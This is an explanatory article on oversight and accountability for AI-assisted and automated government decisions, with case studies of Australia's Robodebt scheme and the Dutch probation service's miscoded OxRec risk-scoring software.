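# Oversight and accountability for AI-assisted decisions and claims in government

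## What it means to hold someone accountable for an AI-assisted decision

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to score benefit claimants and offenders, identify contracts and grants to cancel, draft reports and save staff time. They also tell the public how well these systems work. Oversight means that people who are not responsible for these uses and claims check them. Accountability is narrower, and means that an identifiable official or organisation must answer for a decision or claim to someone who can act on the answer. Most of the institutions involved (courts, auditors, parliamentary committees) were created when people, rather than software, made the judgements under review.

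### Decisions, claims and tests

An AI-assisted decision is an official decision that used the output of an AI system as an input, whoever formally signed it. If a caseworker reads a risk score and then stops a payment, the decision is AI-assisted even though the letter carries the caseworker's name. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or triggers without a person judging the individual case. It need not involve AI. For example, a program makes automated decisions if it applies a fixed formula to people's income and sends them demands for the resulting amounts. A decision can be both AI-assisted and automated. The difference affects who can be blamed, because a fully automated decision leaves no caseworker to question, only the people who designed or authorised the system. Officials use "human review" to mean that a person checks the AI output before it takes effect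 and has the power to reject it.

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do or achieve, such as its accuracy, the time it saves or the money it recovers. A false capability claim can go unchallenged for years while ministers base spending on it because, unlike a bad decision, it may not hurt any particular person who would have a reason to complain.

Validation tests such a claim by checking whether it holds for the people and tasks the system is actually used for. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 hide some income. The supplier of its risk-scoring tool says the tool is 90% accurate, meaning that it flags 90% of the dishonest claims and clears 90% of the honest ones. The tool then flags 180 dishonest claims and 980 honest ones, so fewer than one in six of the flagged claimants has hidden anything. The supplier's figure is correct, but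 a caseworker who takes it to mean that a flagged claim is 90% likely to be dishonest is badly wrong. In a town where a fifth of claimants hid income, the same tool would be right about 69% of the people it flagged, so a good result in one place is weak evidence of how reliable the tool's flags will be in another.

Generative AI systems that write text have a distinctive failure called hallucination, in which they present a false statement as fact, such as a reference to a court judgment that does not exist. The invented reference looks just like a real one. An average accuracy figure doesn't help the reader much, because the reader has to check the particular statement against a source outside the system.

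### Five parts of accountability

Much of the research on accountability for algorithms borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. An actor, either an official or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the person or body it answers to. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

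Suppose the benefits office's tool gives one claimant, Ms Adams, a high score because it has mixed up her wages with those of someone with the same name. A caseworker stops her payments, and she appeals. The actor is the benefits office, and the forum is the tribunal that hears her appeal. The office has a duty to explain why it stopped the payments, and "the score was high" is not enough unless it can also say what the score was based on. The tribunal asks about the wages and judges that the office had no evidence against her. The consequence is an order to resume the payments and pay her the money she missed.

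If the office had only put a description of the tool on its website, Ms Adams would have had transparency. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it, because publication does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise anything. He also says consequences must be possible, though they need not follow every time. He avoided the word "sanctions" so that his definition would include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone. Because he counts bad publicity as a consequence, a week of unpleasant headlines would satisfy this last part of the definition, which makes it easy to meet, perhaps too easy.

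The tribunal in the example ruled only on one stopped payment, not on the supplier's 90% claim, which could stay in the brochures even if the office lost a hundred such appeals. It is also not obvious that Ms Adams should have to rely on a tribunal to put her questions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that anyone harmed through blameworthy action nearly always belongs in the forum, with the standing to demand explanations. In practice, she would first have to learn that a score existed.

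### What each forum can compel and impose

Courts and tribunals can order an agency to produce documents and witnesses, annul a decision, or award money. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges work from detailed legal standards. But a court acts only when somebody brings a case. Parliaments can call ministers and officials to give evidence, force a resignation, cut a budget, or change the law. Whether they do so depends a good deal on who holds the majority.

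The other forums are mostly better at finding things out than at imposing consequences. Audit institutions, which are independent of the executive, examine public spending and performance. The American one, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), works for Congress, and federal law (*Availability of information and inspection of records*) gives its head access to agency files. An agency that withholds a record has 20 days to answer a written request. GAO can then report the refusal to the President and Congress, and after another 20 days it can sue. It can also subpoena records from people outside government, which matters when a contractor holds the data. The law denies GAO access to foreign intelligence files, and the President or the budget director can withhold some internal and law-enforcement papers by certifying that disclosure could do substantial harm.

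Once GAO has the records, it can recommend changes but has no authority to make agencies adopt them (GAO, 2014). GAO explained in a 1983 letter that the law requires an agency to report to Congress what action it took, and leaves any further action to Congress. Agencies and Congress still carry out about 77% of GAO's recommendations, according to a ten-year average that GAO staff give in *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up* (INTOSAI Journal). That average counts small and large fixes equally.

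An inspector general is a watchdog inside a US agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. There are 70 statutory inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). An agency head cannot normally block their investigations. Inspectors general cannot punish anyone themselves, but their investigations can lead to prosecution or dismissal. They can subpoena documents, but testimony is harder to get. *House Report 115-799* describes a 2017–18 bill to let them compel testimony from contractors and former federal employees, who are often the people who built a tool and then left.

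Inspectors general are also easier to remove than the law suggests. Early in his second term, President Trump dismissed 18 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the statute requires. A court agreed that the dismissals were improper but did not order reinstatement at that early stage, because he could give notice and dismiss them again. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis in which some of these offices issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026. In autumn 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors general's joint council, and the website that collects their reports was offline for over a month.

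Ombudsmen take complaints from the public about maladministration. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate most federal agencies and the private contractors who deliver government services, with or without a complaint, but not the actions of ministers (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Functions and Decision-Making Powers of the Ombudsman*). The office can demand documents and examine witnesses, but it cannot overturn a decision. *The Law Handbook 2024* (Fitzroy Legal Service, 2024) lists what it can recommend instead, including a fresh decision, a change to a rule, an apology or, in limited circumstances, compensation.

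Inspectorates supervise a field such as schools or policing. They can usually demand records and visit premises, and they publish their findings, but their power to order changes or levy fines varies by statute. Publication alone can have some effect. Bovens notes that Dutch and British school inspectors put their reports online, and that although few parents seem to act on them, head teachers increasingly feel obliged to answer for the results. Anti-corruption bodies tend to have the strongest powers to compel evidence, often including testimony under oath. However, they generally pass evidence to prosecutors rather than impose penalties, and they deal with corruption, which careless decisions don't usually involve.

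Journalists cannot annul a decision, fine an agency or compel an official to answer questions. Like anyone else, they can use freedom-of-information laws, which oblige agencies to release documents on request, subject to exemptions. What they find can expose a false claim. Bovens still counts the media as an informal forum, because publicity can end a career. A news story can also prompt a court case or a parliamentary inquiry, where officials do have to answer.

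### Many hands, and the last pair of hands

All this assumes that the forum can identify the actor who should answer to it. That is hard in Ms Adams's case, because a supplier built the tool, a data team linked the wage records, a procurement officer accepted the 90% figure, a minister wanted savings, and a caseworker with a long queue stopped the payment. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a decision that no one seems responsible for it. AI adds contributors, many of them outside government. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which several actors owe explanations at different stages of an algorithmic system's life. Bovens points out that the problem gets worse over time, because officials often leave before their rules take effect or before anyone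 can see that the rules work badly.

Forums have ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. A court can hold the whole organisation liable, which gets Ms Adams her money, but no individual faces consequences. A parliament can make the minister answer for everyone below. Thompson (2014) criticises this practice in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* because the leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little in political life, and the search for the people who made the mistakes often stops there. Bovens considers it fairest to judge each official on his or her own contribution, but this requires good evidence of who did what.

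Thompson thinks that individual responsibility stretches further than people suppose, provided the investigator describes the failure narrowly enough. Even if nobody caused an oil spill, somebody skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, somebody in the benefits office accepted an untested tool. He also argues that ignorance is a weak excuse when the fault is a common one that any competent official should expect. For harm that still can't be attributed to individuals, he proposes naming overseers in advance, whose job is to watch how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame. He admits it is ironic to add more people to solve a problem caused by having many people involved. His remedy also needs the overseer to stay in post, or at least to hand over properly.

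Thompson cites as a warning the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart, and that may well be right. But Thompson objects that the commission ended up with diagnoses such as a "failure of imagination", from which later officials can't tell which post to redesign.

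People can also be blamed too readily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the operators, working from misleading readings, made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers settled on human error as the cause within two weeks, while the control room's design and the managers who had tolerated faulty equipment got far less attention.

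Her second case, the Air France crash of 2009 that killed 228 people, comes closer to office work. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has functioned correctly if it hands control back with the specified warning, so only the human can be said to have failed. In a benefits office, a rule that "a person always makes the final decision" can likewise put the blame on a caseworker who signed a decision after seeing a score but could not see the muddled wage records behind it.

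Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. In her counterexample, the manufacturer was blamed when software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. She attributes this partly to timing, since the press took up the story nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Harm from a benefits tool often emerges slowly too, so the caseworker will not necessarily be blamed, though that may depend on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened.

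That takes records, which *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides into records *from* a system, such as logs of its inputs and outputs, and records *about* it, such as test results, risk assessments and staff manuals. Ms Adams's tribunal needs the log that shows whose wages went into her score. An auditor looking into the 90% needs the test results. AI registers, the lists that some governments publish of the AI systems they use, are records about systems. Ms Adams could learn from one that the tool exists, but not what it did in her case. Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping, which is understandable because a log of the tool often records what the worker did too.

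When an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, or someone doubts a capability claim, there are four things to find out: who could have checked the claim; who did check it; who answered for it, to which forum and with what consequence; and what record made that possible.

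## How Australia assigned blame for Robodebt

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare overpayments. It used a fixed formula, not AI, and the computer did little more than divide and subtract. It is relevant to AI oversight because it automated decisions on a very large scale and the record of who knew what is unusually complete. A class action, a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) and an anti-corruption investigation have revealed the legal warnings, the redrafting of the Cabinet papers and much of what officials said about both under questioning.

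The Department of Human Services paid benefits and devised Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy.

### How averaging produced false debts

A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but Robodebt relied on tax office data about pay over a whole year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes how the scheme used income averaging to estimate fortnightly earnings. The system divided the year's pay equally among the fortnights, compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits, and treated any excess as undeclared income.

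Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the next 13. While on benefits, she truthfully reports no earnings. Her pay for the year is A$19,500, an average of A$750 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$750 as undeclared income in every fortnight she spent on benefits, or A$9,750 in total, and calculates how much of her benefit she would have lost if she had earned it. She owes nothing, but the government sends her a demand for that amount. The formula works for people who earn the same every fortnight, but many people on benefits have uneven earnings, which is often why they need benefits.

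Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who suspected an overpayment would usually contact the person and look for records from third parties. Officers averaged a year's income only as a last resort, when they could not find enough evidence. Under Robodebt, the woman received a notice inviting her to explain the discrepancy. If she did not reply, or could not show that her old reports were right, the government used her averaged income to decide whether she had been overpaid. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to her. The scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were more than five years old.

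The government collected the money by cutting people's later benefits, taking their tax refunds and withdrawing cash from their bank accounts. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when A$11,500 disappeared from her account, even though she had agreed to a payment plan.

### What Cabinet was not told

Ministers approved Robodebt based on claims that it would save a great deal of money and needed no new law. The judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account of both claims at length. The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself.

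The savings depended on automatic averaging. An early briefing to ministers projected 866,857 checks on recipients and savings of about A$1 billion. Human Services could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, according to the technology news site Information Age's account of the corruption report. Over its three years, the plan therefore called for more than nine times as many checks as staff could do by hand.

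In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services had warned that the law required the department to look at actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might not comply. Policy advice from the same time was that a debt calculated this way might also be wrong. The February 2015 briefing stated that averaging would need a change in the law. It went to two ministers, Scott Morrison at Social Services, who later became prime minister, and Marise Payne at Human Services. Morrison signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

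By 3 March the draft Cabinet submission no longer contained the warning. It stated that no legislation was required and that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income, and it did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, was responsible for much of the change. On 27 February he told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging, and he deleted the references to it from the draft. Deception explains only part of what happened, because by 25 March both officials knew that the plan did use averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that they had come to accept Human Services' view of the law, which was that averaging the income of everyone who failed to reply was no different in principle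 from the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Both inquiries accepted that two of the Human Services officials who held this view did so honestly.

The argument was bad because the old practice had required somebody to look for evidence first. An independent lawyer might well have pointed this out, but nobody consulted one. The corruption report concluded that, with competent independent advice, the scheme would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, "if at all".

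### The Ombudsman and the courts

By the end of 2016 people were publicly criticising the scheme's accuracy and legality. Human Services paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on his own initiative. He asked Social Services what legal advice it had received about averaging. The department left the 2014 advice out of its first answer. It included the advice in its second, but falsely said that it concerned a different proposal. The department also attached a new legal opinion in favour of the scheme, which the Royal Commission later found to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and Human Services restarted the scheme.

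The ombudsman's power to demand documents had been of little use when the department misdescribed the documents it handed over. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. It also found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

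An outside consultancy, PwC, might have provided another check. Human Services hired it in 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. The Royal Commission found that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, told a PwC employee not to deliver the nearly finished report, and that the department paid the rest of the fee anyway. When the corruption investigators demanded PwC's records, they received eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction.

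The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging. Those rulings helped the people who appealed, but the government kept averaging everyone else's income. The scheme stopped only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of it did not comply with the law. That same month, recipients filed a class action in the Federal Court. The government later cancelled the debts and promised to refund what it had wrongly collected.

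By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people through Robodebt and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Beach.

The government settled the class action in 2021 for A$112 million. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reported that he was not convinced the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. He said one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. His view was reasonable on the evidence before him, but that evidence was incomplete. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen.

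Two members of the class then tried to reopen the case to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or did not care whether they were, and harmed people as a result. The government settled again, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. About 125,000 people will share it, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Those who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. People in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died can also claim, if a Robodebt debt contributed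 to the death.

The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the claimed debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected. Without that A$1 billion, the scheme still cost up to A$660 million in settlements, plus refunds and running costs, and averaging produced no lawful savings to offset this.

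Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought that the claim would be hard to prove against individuals but that holding the Commonwealth liable for their acts would have been "smooth sailing". The Commonwealth is paying the compensation, so the money comes from taxpayers, not from the five senior officials whose conduct was the basis of the claim.

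### Two inquiries and one minister

A newly elected government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, and it reported in July 2023. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and made 56 recommendations. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. It made other referrals to the federal police, the Australian Public Service Commission and the heads of departments.

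In April 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) decided to take no action, on the grounds that the Royal Commission had already aired the issues. Hundreds of people complained, and the NACC's Inspector investigated. The Inspector's report, *NACC's decision not to investigate referrals from the Royal Commission*, found that the Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, but attributed no intentional wrongdoing to him. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six deserved investigation. Deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the inquiry, which questioned the six and 33 other witnesses over 35 days of private hearings. The NACC published the resulting report, Operation Myrtleford, on 11 March 2026.

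The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had misled the Social Services officials in 2015. It was not satisfied that he had also meant to mislead Cabinet, since by then he may have believed that no legislation was needed. It found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving the 2014 advice out of the first reply and then knowingly giving him a false account of it. Both findings were for misleading other parts of government, not for designing or running a scheme that took money from people who did not owe it.

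The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, although it thought their conduct would have justified a referral if there had been enough admissible evidence. Withnell had admitted in the private hearings that he rewrote the proposal to suggest there would be no averaging, and that he had always known there would be. Prosecutors cannot use such testimony against the person who gave it, and the commission thought a reasonable doubt would remain without it. It did not refer Wilson for the same reason. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that anti-corruption bodies can override the right not to incriminate oneself, and in return the witness is protected from having the answers used in a prosecution. The protection seems hard to avoid, because without compulsion the public might never have heard the admissions.

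The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Campbell, her department's chief lawyer Annette Musolino, the Social Services official Catherine Halbert, and Morrison.

The two inquiries disagree most sharply about Morrison. According to the Royal Commission, he signed a briefing stating that averaging needed new legislation, and a few weeks later he took to Cabinet a proposal that implied the opposite, without asking what had changed. The Commission concluded that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled".

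The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that departments often disagreed early on but settled their differences while drafting. Ministers therefore treated the final submission as a guarantee from the department heads that those differences had been settled. The committee sat for four to six hours at a time in the weeks before the budget, and its members relied on short summaries from the finance department. If Morrison had asked, his officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme to be lawful.

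This is a good defence against the charge of dishonesty that the corruption commission was considering, but a weaker one against the Royal Commission, which was also asking whether Morrison had done his job. A minister has a duty to ask even if the answer would have been wrong, and asking might have made somebody put the legal argument in writing and defend it. The corruption commission distinguished personal fault from the convention that ministers are responsible for their departments whether or not they are to blame, and it decided only the question of personal fault.

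Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the corruption commission's report. He wrote that it cleared him of misleading Cabinet and showed that his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging was not untrue. The corruption commission did find that the practice existed. However, the Royal Commission had disbelieved his testimony that officials told him about it, and the corruption commission expressly left that point undecided.

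### Whether anyone has been held to account

Ministers in the present government presented the corruption commission's report as the end of a process that had worked. In their *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek noted that the government had accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The corruption commission made no recommendations because it considered changes to the budget process and to how agencies answer the Ombudsman enough to prevent a repeat of the misconduct it had found. The Attorney-General told parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission was complete.

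De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The commentator Kim Wingerei wrote that justice "remains elusive" for the victims. Monash Lens argues more broadly that ministers can escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised them, and describes Morrison as the minister who "orchestrated the whole scheme". That overstates the evidence. Human Services officials devised Robodebt, although Morrison had demanded savings and promised to be a "welfare cop". In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney saw "a measure of accountability" in the findings but objected to the lack of public hearings. She blamed a culture of compliance more than a couple of bad actors.

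The critics are right about punishment. No one faces prosecution as a result of the corruption findings, and the officials in the class action are not paying for the settlement. Two senior officials do have public findings of serious corruption against them, which is a consequence under Bovens's broad definition, so the claim that the architects are untouched goes too far. But a corruption inquiry looks for dishonesty or abuse of trust, and several of the people who made Robodebt possible were, as far as anyone can establish, sincerely wrong about the law and too rushed to check it.

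### The law that has not arrived

Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations went beyond welfare: a consistent legal framework for automated decisions across the federal government, and a body to monitor those decisions. The government accepted both. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and gathered the views of 46 stakeholders. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. At that point, three years after the Royal Commission's report, there was still no government bill.

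Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, tell people when a system had made a decision about them, and explain the decision. Staff would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit the systems on it. OPAX lists the bill as still before parliament, with no recorded vote. Its prospects look poor without government support, and four of the five other bills OPAX lists for Chaney dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

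From 10 December 2026, a more modest rule will require bodies under the Privacy Act to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to a submission by the Attorney-General's Department. This information would not have shown Robodebt's recipients how to prove what they had earned five years earlier.

Meanwhile, the government has introduced an automated tool that sets the level of home support for older Australians. Wright (2026) reported in *No more Robodebt* that Chaney told parliament staff had been unable to override the tool's results for most of a year, even when they believed the results were wrong. The head of the Council on the Ageing, an advocacy group for older people, complained that the tool was deciding people's funding with no human oversight.

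## Who checked the Dutch probation service's risk score

Dutch probation officers, unlike the Australian staff working with the home-support tool, have always been free to disagree with the software's result. But the risk score they used from 2018 was at least slightly wrong for everyone they assessed, and nobody noticed until inspectors examined the software in 2025.

The score comes from OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another offence. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it in 2016. It is an old, well-understood kind of statistical formula that does not learn from use, and people disagree about whether it legally counts as AI. The three Dutch probation organisations (a general one, one run by the Salvation Army and one for people with addictions) together used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and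 2024. Most of what the public knows about its faults comes from *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published on 12 February 2026.

### From thirteen answers to a risk category

After an arrest, the prosecutor can ask the probation service for advice about the suspect. An officer interviews the suspect and people around him, collects records and works through a questionnaire on nine areas of life, including housing, money and addiction. The officer must then fill in OxRec before giving a final assessment of the risk. The advice can recommend conditions, such as treatment or a ban from certain places. It can influence the sentence the prosecutor demands, the sentence the judge imposes, or whether a prisoner is released early. Every advice report gives OxRec's percentage and category. The Inspectorate found 97 published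 judgments that mention an OxRec score, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

OxRec uses thirteen facts about a person: sex, age, time in prison, whether the current offence was violent, whether an earlier one was, marital status, education, employment, income, a score for the neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each fact adds to or subtracts from a total, which the program converts into a probability. The model is a Cox regression, in which adding to the total multiplies the rate at which people reoffend. In the formula for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5, and being a woman subtracts 1.364, which cuts it to about a quarter. A man with a 10% chance of violent reoffending would therefore have a chance of roughly 15% if he also misused drugs.

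Finally, the program sorts the probabilities into categories. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and anything higher is high. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%. Someone with a 36% chance of any new offence within two years and a 7% chance of a violent one is a medium general risk and a low violent risk. A small error near a boundary can move a person into another category, while a larger error in the middle of a category changes only the percentage.

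### Why the inspectors looked

The Inspectorate began supervising algorithms in 2025, largely because of two earlier cases elsewhere in the Dutch government, both of which it cites in explaining its decision. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their benefits, often in full and over small administrative mistakes. A risk-scoring model helped select which applications officials checked, and lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Many families ended up deep in debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In 2024, a later Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in the student finance agency's checks on students who received a grant for living away from home.

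The inspectors chose the probation service for their first such investigation partly because a law professor, Gijs van Dijck, had warned in 2020 that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. Between January and October 2025 they listed seven algorithms and examined four closely: OxRec and three scoring tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. They read the source code and its version history, the design documents, the scientific studies and the training material. They also interviewed five probation officers, managers, privacy staff and outside experts. The worst technical fault they found was unrelated to van Dijck's warning about ethnic profiling.

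### The swapped formulas

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The probation service's software swapped them, so it overstated the risk for people who were not in prison and understated it for prisoners. It also treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there, so for them the two mistakes cancelled out and the software used the right formula. The software also gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 in the general formula instead of 0.571, so drug misuse multiplied the rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77.

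All this had been in the code since the service introduced OxRec in 2018. The service also left out two of the original model's inputs, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis. To keep ethnicity out of the score, it gave everybody 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. It assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness. An officer who knows that a man has psychosis cannot enter it, so the man's score comes out too low.

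To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. It calculated the result for each combination twice, once with the published model and its Dutch adjustment, and once with the version the probation service had programmed.

| Category compared with the correct calculation | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
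| Same | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The general risk was too low for 75% of the combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and too high for the rest, by 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending were much smaller because the two violence formulas that were swapped are more alike.

The Inspectorate summarised these results as a wrong category in about 21% of cases for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending, and the government has repeated those figures. But they are percentages of the possible combinations of answers. Each combination counts equally, however many people it describes, if any, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be larger or smaller.

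The direction of the errors could differ as well. Three of the four possible answers to the question about time in prison are six months or longer, so long-term prisoners, whose risk the swap understated, probably make up most of the combinations. But the probation service also assesses many suspects and offenders who are not in prison, and the swap raised their scores. These figures therefore don't show that OxRec mainly understated risk.

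### Why the Dutch validation missed it

The probation service had OxRec tested on Dutch people before using it. The developers compared its predictions with what happened to 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012, and the results appeared in a scientific journal. This was more validation than many government tools get. But the developers tested the published formula, and the errors were in the software the service used to apply it. According to the Inspectorate, the service lacked adequate software tests to find them. Someone could have calculated a few scores by hand from the published study, including one for a prisoner and one for a non-prisoner, and compared them with the scores the software gave.

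The validation had also given some reasons for caution. The developers built the original model from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners released before 2010. For a pair of Swedes, one who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score about 75% of the time. In the Dutch test this fell to 68%, while random guessing would give 50%. OxRec also considerably overestimated how many Dutch people would reoffend. The developers corrected the average by lowering everyone's predicted chance by the same factor, but this left the Swedish weights in place. If unemployment, for example, is a weaker sign of future crime in the Netherlands than in Sweden, the model still gives it too much weight.

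Eleven of the thirteen inputs are also defined differently in the Netherlands than in the Swedish data. For example, the Swedish data counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. Leaving out an input causes a similar problem, because the researchers estimated all the weights together and each one depends on the others. Filling in a group average is a reasonable way to test a model on a whole population, but it produces errors when officers score individuals. The usual remedy is to estimate all the weights again without the missing inputs. The service could have done this with the Dutch data it had collected since 2018, but it did not, and it had no plans for regular validation when the inspectors arrived.

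No single person or committee was responsible for maintaining the risk tools. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, whose boards made decisions on ad hoc advice. The service's data protection impact assessment, a legally required review of privacy risks, covered its advice work as a whole but did not mention algorithms.

OxRec was quite open by government standards. Its formula, including the weights, was public, and suspects' lawyers could find its score in the advice report. The inspectors had access to the code, but an outsider would have had to work through the calculation with the thirteen answers from a particular case to discover that the software was using the wrong formula.

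### Whether probation officers corrected the score

The government's main defence is that OxRec only assists a professional. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the MP Coenradie asked why people had the impression that "the computer decides". Van Bruggen, the junior justice minister, replied that according to the probation service the score was a "mirror" for the officer's judgement and did not replace it.

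There is a respectable case for having officers compare their judgement with an algorithm's score. The probation service cites research in which professional judgement combined with an algorithm led to better advice than judgement alone. Officers often never learn whether the people they assessed went on to reoffend, so they can't reliably learn from experience who is a risk. A statistical model adds information about what happened to similar people. But officers who get no feedback on their own predictions get none on OxRec's either, so they are poorly placed to notice that its scores are wrong.

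The way the service introduced OxRec made this worse. The software showed the score just before it asked for the officer's final judgement, and the Inspectorate thought this order could anchor the officer to the number. Officers who departed from the score had to give reasons. They could not see how much each answer had contributed to it, and their training did not explain enough for them to tell when it was less reliable. A training podcast compared an officer's own judgement to a coin toss. It also suggested that if an officer considered someone a medium risk but OxRec's result was low, the officer could check whether the score was a point or two short of medium and adjust their judgement accordingly. This advice treated the model as precise to within a percentage point, although its average error on general risk was about five percentage points.

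In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category 78% of the time. For the sexual offence tools, the figure was 82.1%. Agreement alone does not prove that officers deferred to the score, because an officer's judgement and a good model's result should often match when both are based on the same criminal record. The Inspectorate could not establish what the officers would have concluded without the score.

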